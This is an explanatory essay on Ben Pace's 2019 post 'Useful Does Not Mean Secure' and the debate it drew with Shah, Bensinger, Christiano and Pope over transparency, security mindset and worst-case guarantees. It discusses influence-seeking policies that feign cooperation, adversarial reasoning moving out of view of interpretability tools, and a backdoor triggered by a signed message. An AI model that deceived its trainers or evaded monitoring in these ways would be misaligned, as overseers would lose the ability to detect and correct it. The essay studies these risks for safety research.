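# Ben Pace's "Useful Does Not Mean Secure" and Paul Christiano's prosaic alignment

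## What the post argued and what it was answering

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to do what their designers and users want. One long-running disagreement in the field is whether seeing more of what happens inside an AI system helps researchers make it safer or only more useful. In *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, published in late November 2019 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place, Ben Pace argued that a system can become more useful without becoming any safer. He reasoned that a system can work well from day to day and still be vulnerable to a capable adversary, and that with advanced AI the adversary may arise inside the system itself.

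Pace helped run LessWrong and called himself a layman on the details of machine learning. He was answering Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Pace took his picture of the danger from Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time. Christiano later ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, then moved to the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). The background to the exchange also includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers, especially Eliezer Yudkowsky, think a good outcome is much less likely than Christiano or Shah do.

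"Prosaic alignment" is Christiano's 2016 term for the task of aligning "prosaic AGI". Prosaic AGI is artificial general intelligence that can replicate human behaviour and is built with roughly the existing machine-learning methods, without new insight into the nature of intelligence. He gave it a better than 10 per cent chance of happening and expected it to come from reinforcement learning, in which a training process strengthens whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward. Nobody knew how to write a reward that captures human wishes instead of some easily calculated stand-in such as profit. A very capable system trained on profit might sell cheaper goods, but it might also manipulate customers and governments. Christiano wanted people to start on the problem early because he thought building prosaic AGI would teach them little about how to align it.

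### The thread under Hubinger's post

The dispute began in early November of that year, when Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, described the views of Chris Olah, the head of an interpretability team at OpenAI. Interpretability, or transparency, is the ability to see and understand what a model is computing. Olah hoped that researchers would use it to audit models before releasing them, and eventually to design models deliberately instead of by trial and error, as they do now. Hubinger added that the audits help as long as the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools.

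Olah also addressed the worry that better understanding would bring powerful AI sooner. He bet that this would happen only if designing systems from understanding worked better than automated search. In that case the whole field would have turned towards understanding its systems, and he expected the benefit to alignment to outweigh the lost time.

Raymond Arnold, commenting as Raemon, found this clever, which made him wary of it. He imagined a world where opaque methods never reach general intelligence, but moderately well-understood methods do and still aren't reliable enough to align. Hubinger replied that opaque methods could probably get there too, since evolution had reached general intelligence by blind search.

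Shah denied that any cleverness was involved. He wrote that people make useful things that do what they want by understanding how the parts work and putting them together on purpose, while things thrown together at random fail or have side effects. On that view, the first-order effect of understanding AI better is that people build AI that does what they want. Arnold feared a second-order effect, which occurs only if a dangerous middle region exists and we are just below it, and Shah said he discounts effects steeply with each such step. He added that Arnold's model seemed to leave no hope. If the dangerous stage comes before the safe one, research has to pass through it, and the best remaining plans are to race across or work in secret.

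Arnold still disagreed. He thought some understanding might be worse than none, because it is enough to accomplish some things but not enough for everything that has to go right. Shah conceded that his view would be a poor guide if AI capability jumped suddenly. Pace then began writing a comment, but it grew long, so he made it a post.

### Pace's argument

Pace said he was mostly restating things that Christiano and Yudkowsky had written, from the perspective someone might take by concentrating entirely on one part of Christiano's thinking. Much of the essay is conditional on a threat that Pace borrows and does not try to prove, which affects how much the essay can establish.

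Pace starts from the core aim of AI research, which is to create optimisers (processes that search for ways to bring about some outcome) much more powerful than any humanity now contains. Engineers in every field face hackers, rivals and hostile governments, but AI researchers could also build an opponent themselves. Ordinary software with a mistake in it mostly does something stupid or stops, whereas an AI system that is not quite what its builders wanted might competently optimise for something else.

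Pace argues that making a useful machine-learning system more powerful also makes all the optimisation running through it more intelligent, including any part that works against its builders. A safeguard that held at one level of capability may fail at the next, even though the system was useful the whole time. So as capability rises towards the superhuman, the builders' main job changes from making the system useful to making it secure.

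This argument holds if the system already contains some adversarial process. If it doesn't, scaling won't strengthen anything hostile, and Shah's engineer who understands the parts and assembles them carefully has no adversary to defend against. Pace's reason for expecting such a process came from part II of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which Christiano had posted on LessWrong in March 2019.

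The mechanism there is selection. Machine learning tries out enormous numbers of policies (rules for turning situations into actions) and keeps those that score well on a training objective. Once the search reaches policies that understand the world well, some of them may be influence-seeking, meaning that they act to gain and keep influence. Such policies would also score well, because doing well in training is a good way to obtain influence, so the training score cannot distinguish them from policies that simply pursue the intended goal. Christiano warned that choosing systems that seem nice and straightforward does not help much, since that makes seeming nice the best strategy for an influence-seeker.

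Christiano called efforts to suppress influence-seeking policies "immune systems" and said they depend on the suppressor understanding the situation better than the influence-seeker does. Once machine-learning systems are more sophisticated than people, people will have to automate the suppression, but the automated suppressors come from the same kind of training and could also become influence-seekers.

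Pace quoted these passages, along with Christiano's admission that he did not know how often influence-seeking policies would turn up, but left out the discussion of likelihood that follows. Christiano worried that a great many goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. He was somewhat reassured that training modifies successful policies gradually, so a policy might settle into doing roughly the right thing before influence-seeking became sophisticated enough to do well in training. This reassured him only partly, because a later and more capable policy with an imperfect grasp of its goal could improve its score just as well by becoming slightly more influence-seeking. He concluded that meeting such behaviour "by default" was very plausible, and that getting it almost every time, even after a concerted effort to avoid it, was possible but less likely. Pace's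 source therefore presents his adversary as a serious possibility, but some way short of certain. Christiano was also describing what happens if people fail to solve alignment, which leaves open how likely he thought that failure was.

### The analogies

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, points out that nobody treats "bridges that stay up" as a separate field from bridge-building. Pace extended the comparison by imagining a bridge that, if built not quite well enough, looks for its own weak points, conceals them until it can bring itself down all at once, and then destroys every other bridge in the world. His version makes clear, as Russell's does not, that engineers can make safety part of ordinary practice because wind and traffic do not seek out their mistakes. A safety margin calculated for such loads is little guide to whether a bridge would survive a load that searched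 for its weakest joint. But Pace assumes without argument that an AI built not quite well enough would work against its builders rather than fail in an ordinary way, which was the point in dispute.

Pace's second comparison was Google. As he understood the history, the company began with expertise in computer networks and had to become expert in security, because for a while its main changes to Search were meant to stop people gaming PageRank, the algorithm that ranks pages. This is a fair example of how success can attract attacks and change the nature of the work. But the attackers were outside the system, nobody doubted that they existed, and they were no cleverer than Google's engineers. Google also did the security work, because a search engine that anyone can game is not useful. That is rather good evidence for the optimistic position Pace ascribes to Christiano and Shah.

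The third case concerns repair and draws on a public exchange among AI researchers that Pace had archived as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Francesca Rossi had said there that she would include value alignment, hard as it is, when designing intelligent machines. Yann LeCun made what Pace thought was a subtly different point, that only rather incompetent builders would lack a way to add new terms to a machine's objective once unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. Pace compared this with running a government computer network. Waiting to fix what breaks can be reasonable if the danger is that somebody will type in a strange input by accident, but an intruder will already be inside and acting by the time anyone notices. In Pace's view, someone who patches a single flaw and then relaxes is betting that nothing more powerful than human civilisation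 is searching for the next one. He is right that this is a bet, but whether it is a bad one depends on whether such a searcher exists and how early it appears, since people could survive a weak adversary that they catch in the act and learn from it.

Pace's fullest example, a prison, illustrates his claim about transparency. The staff want prisoners to help with errands and maintenance. Prisoners who work unobserved may conspire by making weapons, digging tunnels or using the office computers to contact the outside world. So the staff begin to watch office block 17, where they reward good work with special food and entertainment, withdraw these for bad work, and punish any plotting they see. Work in block 17 improves, but the prisoners who were going to dig a tunnel there now dig it in block 18. The staff can watch more blocks and get more useful work each time, but the plotting moves to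 wherever they are not looking. Keeping the prisoners in therefore takes a security expert, even though a good manager could run the errands.

Pace pointed out that researchers can already read every weight in a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts), but they don't understand the network at the level where plans would show up. Each advance in understanding lets them monitor another part of the network and use what they find to reward good behaviour and penalise bad. Pace saw no guarantee that this would stop adversarial reasoning from moving to a part they still could not follow.

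This refutes the idea that more transparency must mean more security. Pace did not claim to show that transparency usually fails, and his general prior was that more understanding is better. The example also depends on the prisoners being hostile before the monitoring began and knowing which rooms the guards are watching. If the guards instead watched a random half of the blocks each day, without notice, they would miss a tunnel that takes a week to dig less than 1% of the time. But if researchers penalise only what they can read in a trained network, training may shift the bad behaviour out of sight even though nothing in the network knows where they are looking. Olah and his co-authors had given a similar warning, which Hubinger quoted in his post, that a model trained to look right through an interpretability tool may end up fooling the tool's users. The prisoners' hostility is harder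 to carry over to AI, because prisons receive people who already want to get out, whereas training produces policies from scratch. Researchers who can see into the training process early might keep hostile policies from forming.

In the essay, Pace objected to the inference that understanding a system better means being closer to a secure one. Summaries that present the essay as an attack on prosaic alignment are mistaken. Pace used that phrase once, about LeCun, who in his reading thought that nobody could usefully discuss safe AGI before knowing how to build it. The first study Pace recommended, by Hubinger and four colleagues, is about when a trained model itself becomes an optimiser and what it optimises for, which is a question about systems built with today's methods. He thought even the interpretability work that started the argument "mostly seems very helpful". MIRI's researchers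 did doubt that anyone could align prosaic AGI, but Pace did not argue that in the essay.

### What Christiano and Shah expected

Pace described a position that would answer his worry. On this view, the AI field will get security right by default, even though security is not normally central to an engineering field. The reasoning is that a system that turns on its users is not useful, so people trying to build useful systems will have to solve the new security problem along the way. He took this to be the "mainline expectation" of both Christiano and Shah, but noted that both still saw a lot of value in extra work on the problem.

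Pace's account of the two men can be checked against interviews that the research group AI Impacts had held with them that August. In *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future about 10 per cent worse in expectation. He said he had made the number up, and it covered only cases in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and get one that is not even trying to. He thought a thorough effort might halve the loss, and a single researcher might contribute a thousandth of that improvement, or one part in 20,000 of the value of the future. So Pace was right that Christiano was fairly hopeful and still thought the work well worth doing.

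Christiano's reasons for hope are more varied than Pace's account suggests. He called them "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a last chance to escape harm. There might be no real problem, though he put the odds that a non-trivial one exists at about two to one. People might cope with it just by trying. Researchers might solve it on paper in advance, to which he gave at least one chance in three. People might decline to build systems that would destroy what they value, and even unaligned AI might turn out less bad than feared. Only the second reason, that people might cope just by trying, is close to the view Pace ascribed to him, and Christiano was not comfortable relying on it. He said the basic disagreement between optimists and pessimists was over a common opinion in machine learning, that people will try many things and something will probably work, and he did not endorse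 that opinion. He thought relying on a lot of trial and error was "pretty bad", and that prosaic AI was about as unfavourable a case for alignment as there could have been.

One of his reasons for optimism is also weaker than it sounds. He argued that few things can each reduce the future's value by a tenth, because a hundred of them would leave almost nothing (0.9 to the hundredth power is about 0.003 per cent). A commenter on Shah's summary of the interviews in the *Alignment Newsletter* objected that this argument is about where value lies, not what is likely. If someone falls from a 90-storey building, most of the expected value is in the worlds where there is a net, but the person will still almost certainly die.

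Pace's description fits Shah much better. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah gave roughly 90 per cent odds that things would go well even if the AI safety field vanished, as long as its past work and the conscientious researchers already in AI remained. His main reason was that systems would first fail in ways people could survive, and that researchers would fix the cause instead of working around it. He cited as a precedent the large body of fairness research that followed the discovery that AI systems were treating people unfairly. He thought that if AI did cause extinction, it would almost certainly do so by deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught a system deceiving people earlier. He also thought a catastrophe could happen without deception, if people slowly handed the economy over to AI systems and lost control of the future.

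Shah qualified the figure in the LessWrong discussion of Bergal's *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*. It covers only what he called adversarial optimisation, where an AI system is trying to accomplish one thing, humans want another, and the two conflict. He wrote that he might have said 80 or 95 if asked at another time of day. The figure depends most on AI progress being gradual. Shah told AI Impacts that if AI went from below human level to far beyond it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at about 70 per cent, a number he trusted even less than the others because he could not picture such a world.

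## The replies to the post and MIRI's case for a security mindset

Two people, Shah and Rob Bensinger, answered Pace at length in the comments under *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*. Bensinger works in communications at MIRI and usually posts in a personal capacity. He had commented on a draft of the essay, and in the thread he explained the views of Yudkowsky and his colleagues. Christiano did not take part.

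### Shah's reply

Shah said his view was "a little more disjunctive" than Pace had made it sound, and listed five ways in which things might turn out all right:

- The problem proves too hard, and people coordinate to avoid it, either by not building powerful AI or by limiting the kinds they build.
- Very capable systems turn out not to have explicit goals. Humans are capable and only loosely goal-directed.
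- No large gap in optimising power opens up, because slightly smarter-than-human systems make people more capable too, as the internet did.
- Powerful optimisation arrives but is never adversarial. Researchers solve alignment for a small increase in intelligence, and the resulting systems help design their successors.
- Patches are enough. Shah disliked this one, because nobody had said what counts as a patch, and on some definitions he was confident that patches would fail.

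Keeping up with AI, aligning each generation with help from the last, and patching faults as they appear all need time between one level of capability and the next, so a sudden jump would rule out all three escapes. Shah made his whole comment conditional on continuous takeoff, meaning that capability rises without sudden large jumps, and said he would otherwise be much less optimistic.

His main disagreement with Pace was about what to aim for. He accepted that anyone facing a powerful adversarial optimiser needs security, but he thought that "we can just not build powerful adversarial optimizers". He would first try to make systems that are trying to do what people want. If that failed, he would keep them weak or not build them, and only as a last resort would he build a hostile system and then secure it.

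In Pace's prison example, the inmates are already hostile and dig wherever the guards are not looking. Shah instead imagined a detector that looks for adversarial optimisation to stop it from arising. While the detector works, no strong adversary is working against it. It may still miss something by chance, and what it misses may turn into an adversary that people can no longer easily correct. So the detector needs a very low failure rate, but it does not have to withstand an attacker. This standard is easier to meet because testers can estimate how often random failures happen. A second check of a different kind will also catch some of what the first one misses, whereas an attacker would look for a case that gets past both.

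Shah himself gave a reason to doubt that the failures would stay random. In a draft summary of the post for his newsletter, he noted that using transparency tools during training selects for models whose adversarial thinking the tools cannot detect. His easier standard is therefore much better suited to a detector that developers use only to audit a finished model than to one they also use during training.

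### Why MIRI wants a security mindset without an attacker

Bensinger pointed out that Shah's advice sounded, on the surface, like Yudkowsky's. In notes called "AI safety mindset", Yudkowsky distinguished security that keeps out a little brother, security that keeps out major governments, and security that stops a superintelligence from getting what it wants. He thought nobody could obtain the last kind, or know that they had it, so the first line of defence had to be an AI that does not want to hurt anyone. He left open whether an explosive-laced bunker around the machine would be a worthwhile backup.

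Yudkowsky turned this into two design rules. Under his omnipotence test, developers consider what would happen if the system suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the result would be bad, only the system's ignorance or weakness is preventing harm, and the programmers should treat this as a bug even if they expect it never to matter. He compared such a system to a space probe that would crash if all the other planets lined up. The non-adversarial principle rules out any design that pits the AI's wits against its operators'. Developers therefore should not run a search for ways to hurt them, even if they are sure it will find none.

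The omnipotence test is a clear standard for design, but it is nearly unusable at present for testing a trained neural network, because nobody can give a network unlimited power and watch what it does, or yet confidently infer its aims from its weights. A developer who took the test literally would have to stop using today's methods, which is roughly what MIRI's researchers concluded.

Shah and Yudkowsky both wanted to avoid creating the adversary, but they disagreed about how hard that is. According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky thinks most of the difficulty, and most of the resemblance to computer security, lies in reaching a point where no adversary appears.

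Yudkowsky had set out the habit of mind he wanted in two dialogues in 2017. In the first, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a character called Amber wants to protect a file of passwords by encrypting it. Coral replies that a computer able to decrypt the file must hold the key, which a thief can also steal. Amber suggests hiding the key somewhere else, so that the thief has to steal two things. Coral calls this ordinary paranoia, because it adds an obstacle without removing the weakness. She wants a computer that can check a password without storing it. The usual method is to store only the output of a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse, and to compare outputs when somebody logs in, so there is no key to steal.

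The second dialogue, on what Yudkowsky called the logistic success curve, is about how much a little extra care helps. On such a curve the probability of success is 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), where x is the logarithm of the odds, so the same improvement in the odds raises the probability by very different amounts at different points. A project with odds of 1 to 1,000 that improves them tenfold has only about a 1 per cent chance of success, while a project at even odds that does the same reaches 91 per cent. Yudkowsky thought projects without a security mindset from the start were near the bottom of the curve, where a few added precautions hardly help. Christiano's guess of a 10 per cent loss puts the world much higher up, and the curve by itself gives no reason to prefer either starting point.

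Both dialogues are about software with human attackers, so they do not explain why the same habit should matter when there is no attacker. Bensinger took his answer from Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director. Soares imagined a program with a dozen flaws, none serious in ordinary use. An intelligent attacker can find all twelve and chain them into a break-in that would never happen by accident. Soares then said that adversarial behaviour by AI was not the problem he meant. Like the attacker, an AI system searches a very large space of possibilities, and the best-scoring option is often at an extreme, where the designers' assumptions no longer hold. The code therefore has to work "on all the paths you weren't visualizing".

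Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, had made the general point in a 2018 essay, "Optimization Amplifies". He began with the puzzle of finding the smallest whole number above 1 that can be written with only 0s and 1s in every base from 2 to some limit. The answer is 3 if the limit is base 3, 4 if it is base 4, and 82,000 if it is base 5, so anyone who guessed from the small cases would be badly wrong. Searching for the best option similarly makes rare exceptions important. Suppose one plan in a million contains a loophole that makes it score better than any plan without one. Someone who picks a plan at random will almost never get one with the loophole, but a program that compares ten million plans and keeps the best almost certainly will.

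I find this the strongest part of MIRI's case because it doesn't need the hostile policy that Pace had to borrow from Christiano. But it depends on how hard the system searches and on whether its measure of success stops matching what people want when pushed to extremes.

### How far the two sides moved

Shah had commented on Garrabrant's essay when it came out. He accepted that the argument held for a vastly superhuman intelligence, but noted that people keep one another in check fairly well without a deep understanding of how humans work. He wondered whether that could continue step by step as AI improved. He also suspected that the systems people deploy would not look like a single agent optimising for particular preferences, though he said at the time that he could not really articulate why.

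In the 2019 thread, Shah thanked Bensinger for helping him understand MIRI's position, which he said he probably should have worked out from Soares and Garrabrant, and gave several reasons to expect fewer extreme outcomes. The first was common sense. A system that ruthlessly pursues one explicitly written goal will repeatedly break obvious unstated rules, so Shah thought the approach would be "dead in the water" well before human-level intelligence. Systems that do get that far will have to understand those rules somehow.

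Shah also expected such systems to be uncertain about their goal. An extreme state of the world tends to be good for only a few goals, so a system unsure which goal is right has reason to avoid it. Systems that learn from human conventions would probably also pick up human aversion to risk.

His last reason was a "broad basin of corrigibility". A corrigible system tries to keep people in control, for example by letting them correct it or switch it off. The idea of the basin is that a system that starts out only roughly corrigible should become more so, because it helps people find and fix what is wrong with it. Shah added that it is easy to learn that humans don't want to die, and that many other constraints are also easy to learn.

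Shah was right that capable systems would need common sense, but each of his reasons assumes that a system will act on what it knows. A system can learn that people do not want to die without giving that fact any weight, just as a fraudster understands that the victims want to keep their money. Uncertainty about a goal helps only if the true goal is among the possibilities the system takes seriously. Garrabrant's point applies to learned constraints too, since a strong search will look for whatever the constraints fail to cover. Shah's reasons make disaster less likely than it would be with a crude goal-maximiser, but they give no estimate of how much less.

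He also objected on practical grounds. He agreed that an approach that survives an unexpected surge in optimisation is better, other things being equal, but he thought it would take much more time and effort, and that whether the world could spare them was an empirical question. Waiting might also do harm if advanced AI would reduce other threats to humanity. He did not expect people to agree to hold back because of a warning that "everything we know suggests this will work, but it could fail".

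A few weeks later, Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020) included the argument that strong optimisation leads to extreme outcomes, which call for a security mindset and perhaps proof-level guarantees. Shah was summarising other people's views, so this does not show that he had come to agree. He also wrote in the review that robustness to every kind of mistake is too much to ask, since humans do not have it, and that what matters is that a system is always trying to do what people want.

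### The speed of takeoff

In the thread, Pace also revised his understanding of Yudkowsky's position. He had thought it rested on a belief that AI capability would jump. He now saw that Yudkowsky also objected to assuming it would not, for the same reason that a security expert rejects any argument containing the step "I'm sure nothing like that will ever happen". Pace thought this might be a deep crux of the disagreement. Shah's optimism depended on capability growing continuously, and under Yudkowsky's rule, a safety case can't depend on that assumption, however likely it is to be true.

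The rule cannot be absolute, because every plan depends on some assumption. Yudkowsky's alternative, for example, would depend on there being time to carry it out. A better reading of the rule is that a plan should not end in catastrophe if a merely probable assumption turns out to be false.

Bensinger then corrected Pace on one point. Yudkowsky does strongly believe that jumps will happen, but as far as Bensinger knew, Yudkowsky's crux was how capable the systems become and how fast, regardless of whether progress is continuous. Capability that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year without ever jumping. Shah's hope that people would learn from survivable failures therefore depends on having enough time to find and fix the cause of a failure before the next, more capable system arrives. In his 2020 review, Shah described whether people will have time to react to problems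 as they arise as the main issue at stake in the takeoff debate. He thought recent progress had come largely from using more computing power, which suggested a more continuous takeoff.

In an interview with Sam Harris that Bensinger quoted, Yudkowsky cited AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as evidence that AI could advance quickly. It taught itself to play Go better than any human in less than a day, without studying human games. Yudkowsky thought general AI might gain power in a year or less, and that rival developers would meanwhile drop safety work to stay ahead. AlphaZero shows that one training run can overtake centuries of human learning, but it is weaker evidence about the field as a whole. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo had beaten a professional player in 2015, about two years before AlphaZero, so anyone watching computer Go had some notice. Go also has fixed rules that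 a computer can simulate perfectly, unlike running a company or a laboratory.

In reply to *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Bensinger listed several of Yudkowsky's key claims, including that the important problems do not show up in the same way when people are just trying to get today's machine-learning systems working. This claim does not depend on takeoff speed. If it is right, even a slow takeoff would give developers plenty of practice on the wrong problems. Yudkowsky and Soares argued this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They separate the time before an AI can overpower humanity, when researchers can learn from mistakes, from the time after, when what they learned has to work on the first attempt. They compare the task to launching space probes, running nuclear reactors and securing computers, and expect it to combine the difficulties of all three.

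### Quintin Pope's objection

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope criticized the analogy to computer security itself in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argued that most fields are unlike computer security and that people do not bring a security mindset to them. He thought training a model was more like raising a child, which nobody does by asking how an attacker would exploit each lesson. A deployed model may meet hostile users, but the training process has no adversary comparable to a hacker.

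One commenter argued that security differs from ordinary software engineering in whether the system is "thinking back", and that alignment researchers should routinely ask what happens if the AI thinks about their proposal. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be thinking back and that a security mindset would then be appropriate, but he argued that the laws governing how training works do not think back. He wanted research to concentrate on building AI that does not game its specifications, and he thought the field had already made enormous progress on this, mostly by using large pretrained models.

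Pope's concession leaves less in dispute than the title of his post suggests. He is right that the mathematics of training is not hostile, but Soares had already said that he was not relying on hostility. A search that rewards high scores can find a loophole without any intent to do so, and if the loophole is a policy that only appears to cooperate, the builders then have an opponent. How often training produces such policies is an empirical question that remains open. The child-rearing comparison does little to answer it, because children inherit much of human nature and parents do not select among millions of candidates by their scores.

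The disagreement was also partly about what "security mindset" means. Pope took it to mean that intuitions from computer security are good guides to which alignment research will be hard or valuable. Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky had taken the term from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who uses it for the habit of asking how a thing could fail. One can adopt Schneier's habit and still agree with Pope that experience with hackers is a poor guide to neural networks.

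### MIRI's search for another method

Pace described MIRI's own approach in a further comment. As he understood it, MIRI's researchers thought there was probably no findable way to stop sufficiently advanced machine learning from producing powerful optimisers that exploit the system. They did not think gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights by which networks learn, could produce optimisation that anyone could secure, so they were looking for a different basis for optimisation. Pace had the impression that they were making some progress but could not tell whether it was fast enough.

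He could not tell because MIRI kept this research private by default. MIRI's *December 2019 Newsletter* (2019) linked to a comment by Soares on how the policy worked and announced that the institute had hired five new research staff, including Hubinger. MIRI kept the research private partly because better understanding might also speed up AI, the worry that had started the argument between Arnold and Shah. MIRI had illustrated this worry with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic puts hard limits on the error in a calculation and does not make a system more capable. Probability theory also helps people reason about a system, but it is central to modern image classifiers too. MIRI could not say in advance which kind of result its own work would produce.

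In its update at the end of 2020, MIRI reported that the new research push had largely failed, meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. This is evidence against the idea that a small group could find a more securable alternative to prosaic methods in a few years, but not about whether prosaic methods are secure. Because most of the work stayed private, outsiders cannot judge whether the ideas were wrong or only too slow.

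## Christiano's own work on worst-case guarantees

By the time Pace published his essay, Christiano had been writing about worst cases for almost two years. In February 2018 he argued that if a system could quickly do irreversible damage, its builders need more than good average performance on the training data. They also need to know that it will never fail too badly, even on unfamiliar inputs or with tiny probability. He thought the difficulty of getting that assurance, combined with unlucky facts about neural networks, was one of the most likely reasons prosaic alignment might prove impossible. But he had not seen a convincing reason why researchers couldn't get it. He did not work on any of the methods he discussed.

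### Malign and benign failures

Christiano's hope depended on aiming for less than perfect reliability. A system fails benignly when it performs badly in a new situation that it can't handle. It may behave erratically, or an outside attacker may exploit the failure. Christiano compared these failures to ordinary security holes, which give people opportunities to hurt one another but don't consistently push the world away from what humans value. Benign failures can still be disastrous when the stakes are high, but he thought eliminating them in the worst case was neither possible nor necessary.

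A system fails malignly when it stays competent but uses its intelligence to pursue a goal nobody intended. For example, a medical AI fails benignly if it prescribes a useless drug for a rare disease it has never seen, but malignly if it understands the disease and prescribes whatever keeps the patient coming back. Christiano thought malign failures were less likely than benign ones, and that builders might be able to rule them out even in the worst case.

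Under this division, the people who gamed Google's rankings in Pace's analogy were exploiting benign failures, while the adversary Pace feared inside the system would be a malign failure. Christiano was therefore asking for much less than a system nobody can hack.

Christiano admitted that malign failures can be hard to distinguish from failures caused by ignorance. Suppose a system guesses what a person wants and then searches every possible strategy for the one that best satisfies the guess. If the guess is slightly wrong, the search works against the person, so ignorance has a malign result. He hoped that corrigible systems would separate the two kinds of failure more cleanly, but called this hope highly speculative.

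### What clean tests can show

The worst case needs separate treatment because random testing can miss rare failures. Suppose a model fails on one input in a million. A tester who tries 100,000 random inputs has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If people use the model a billion times, it will fail about 1,000 times. For a translation program this is excellent average-case performance, and the developer can deal with complaints as they arrive.

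If a single failure is irreversible, the developer needs a far lower failure rate. To keep the chance of any failure in a billion uses near 1 per cent, the rate must be about 1 in 100 billion. The statistical "rule of three" is that after *n* tests without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Showing a rate of 1 in 100 billion by sampling alone takes about 300 billion clean tests, or 300 for every use they are meant to protect. The tests also have to resemble real use, so they would not detect a model that behaves well until it can tell that testing is over.

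Even this failure rate gives no protection against an adversary who searches for the failing input. A model with one bad input among 2<sup>100</sup> would almost certainly pass random testing, but anyone who found that input could trigger the failure at will. Only a worst-case guarantee, which covers every input the model could receive, rules this out. Shah's detector for adversarial optimisation needed only the very low failure rate, because he expected no adversary to work against it.

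Daniel Ziegler, who worked on the trial reported in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), credited Christiano with dividing the alignment problem in a similar way. In an interview on episode 17 of the podcast *AXRP* (2022), Ziegler explained that one part is oversight, which is difficult because people often can't tell whether an AI's action was good and so can't give it the right training signal. The other part is avoiding catastrophic failures. If no single decision can do much harm, oversight is most of the problem, because further training can correct mistakes before they add up.

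### Three routes to a guarantee

Christiano saw three ways to work towards a guarantee: adversarial training, verification and transparency. All three need an overseer who can recognise a malign failure when shown one. He wanted this overseer to be much smarter than the model, and hoped to achieve this through "amplification", in which people work with AI assistants to make better judgements than they could alone. He suspected that safety researchers were so pessimistic about reliability partly because they pictured people checking models much smarter than themselves.

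In adversarial training, a second system, the adversary, searches for inputs that make the model fail catastrophically, and developers train the model on the inputs it finds. But the search always stops at some point. Christiano imagined a case in which finding the *N*th failure takes 2<sup>*N*</sup> seconds. At that pace, a year of searching finds 23 failures and a thousand years only 33, while the model keeps encountering new situations after deployment. He suggested making the adversary's job easier, for instance by letting it see inside the model or change some of the model's internal computation.

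Evan Hubinger developed one such idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), which he wrote at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance. The adversary can describe a kind of input instead of producing a complete one. Suppose a model would turn on its users only after reading a message signed with a secret key. The adversary can't forge the signature, but it can propose "a message with a valid signature" and penalise the model for any unacceptable behaviour it would show on receiving one. Working out how the model would react to a message that nobody can write requires a good understanding of what happens inside it.

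Shah doubted that adversarial training could ever give a guarantee. In the comments on Christiano's essay, he said an adversary with enough extra information might well find every serious failure, but that it would be very hard to know the adversary had done so.

Verification would supply that knowledge, because it aims to prove mathematically that no input makes the system behave badly. Christiano saw two obstacles. Proving anything about a large network is extremely hard, and nobody knows how to write down what "badly" means. The second seemed to him more likely to rule out verification. One of his answers was to define bad behavior as anything a slow, trusted model of the overseer would reject, and to verify that a faster model never does it.

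Another was to widen the range of attacks under consideration until it becomes easy to rule them all out. A proof that listed every input and showed it to be safe would be impossibly long, but a proof can instead let every number inside a network take any value in some range, including combinations that no real input produces. If nothing in those ranges leads to a catastrophe, no real input does either, and the proof can be short. However, a perfectly safe model may fail the check because of combinations that could never occur.

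Shah objected that with an overseer as the definition, a worst-case guarantee might take orders of magnitude more queries than training the model did. Christiano replied that this need not be true if the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard. For example, a randomly chosen network does not scheme against anyone, so avoiding schemes should take little of a network's capacity. Shah agreed that the number of queries was not a clear obstruction. But a property that most networks have can still be hard to prove of a particular one, and Christiano's reply gives little reason to think the proof would take few queries.

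Christiano begins his argument for transparency with a thought experiment in which aliens breed humans to solve mathematics problems and remove anyone who refuses. After a few generations everyone cooperates, and behavioural tests show nothing wrong. If the aliens could read minds, they might find that people cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave quite differently if they saw a chance to escape.

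Christiano thought researchers could look for such conditional loyalty without analysing every possible input. He argued that a malign failure takes intelligence, and that training makes a part of the network intelligent only if that part does something during training. The part that would later cause the failure must therefore already be active on the training data, where people can observe it. Shah first took this to mean that a model could not behave intelligently outside its training data. Christiano clarified that the intelligent parts only had to have been in use during training, and Shah accepted this. Shah still thought transparency would improve safety but not guarantee it, because nobody could show that the tools reveal every failure in a form people understand.

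Christiano's more serious worry was that developers who repeatedly use transparency tools to find a failure and train it away may remove exactly the failures they can understand and keep the rest. Pace makes nearly the same point with his prison example. Christiano therefore advised that developers who are at all unsure of their methods should treat a single potential catastrophe revealed by their tools as a near miss and seriously rework the project. The warning at the centre of Pace's essay was thus already in Christiano's writing, as a limit on one way of using transparency.

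### Planning for unfavourable facts

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano used "worst case" in a different sense from 2018, when he had asked how a trained model would behave on its worst input. He now asked whether a training method would work whatever turned out to be true of neural networks, including what they learn, how they generalise and how they change as they grow. He wanted a method for which nobody could tell a plausible story ending in "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. The method also had to be competitive with unsafe methods, or developers would have a reason to avoid it.

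Developers could meet one of these standards without meeting the other. They might prove that a particular network never fails malignly on any input, but if the proof works only because that network happened to learn in an orderly way, it would give them no guarantee about the next network. A method that reliably produces well-meaning systems, whatever the facts, could still produce ones that make ordinary mistakes on strange inputs.

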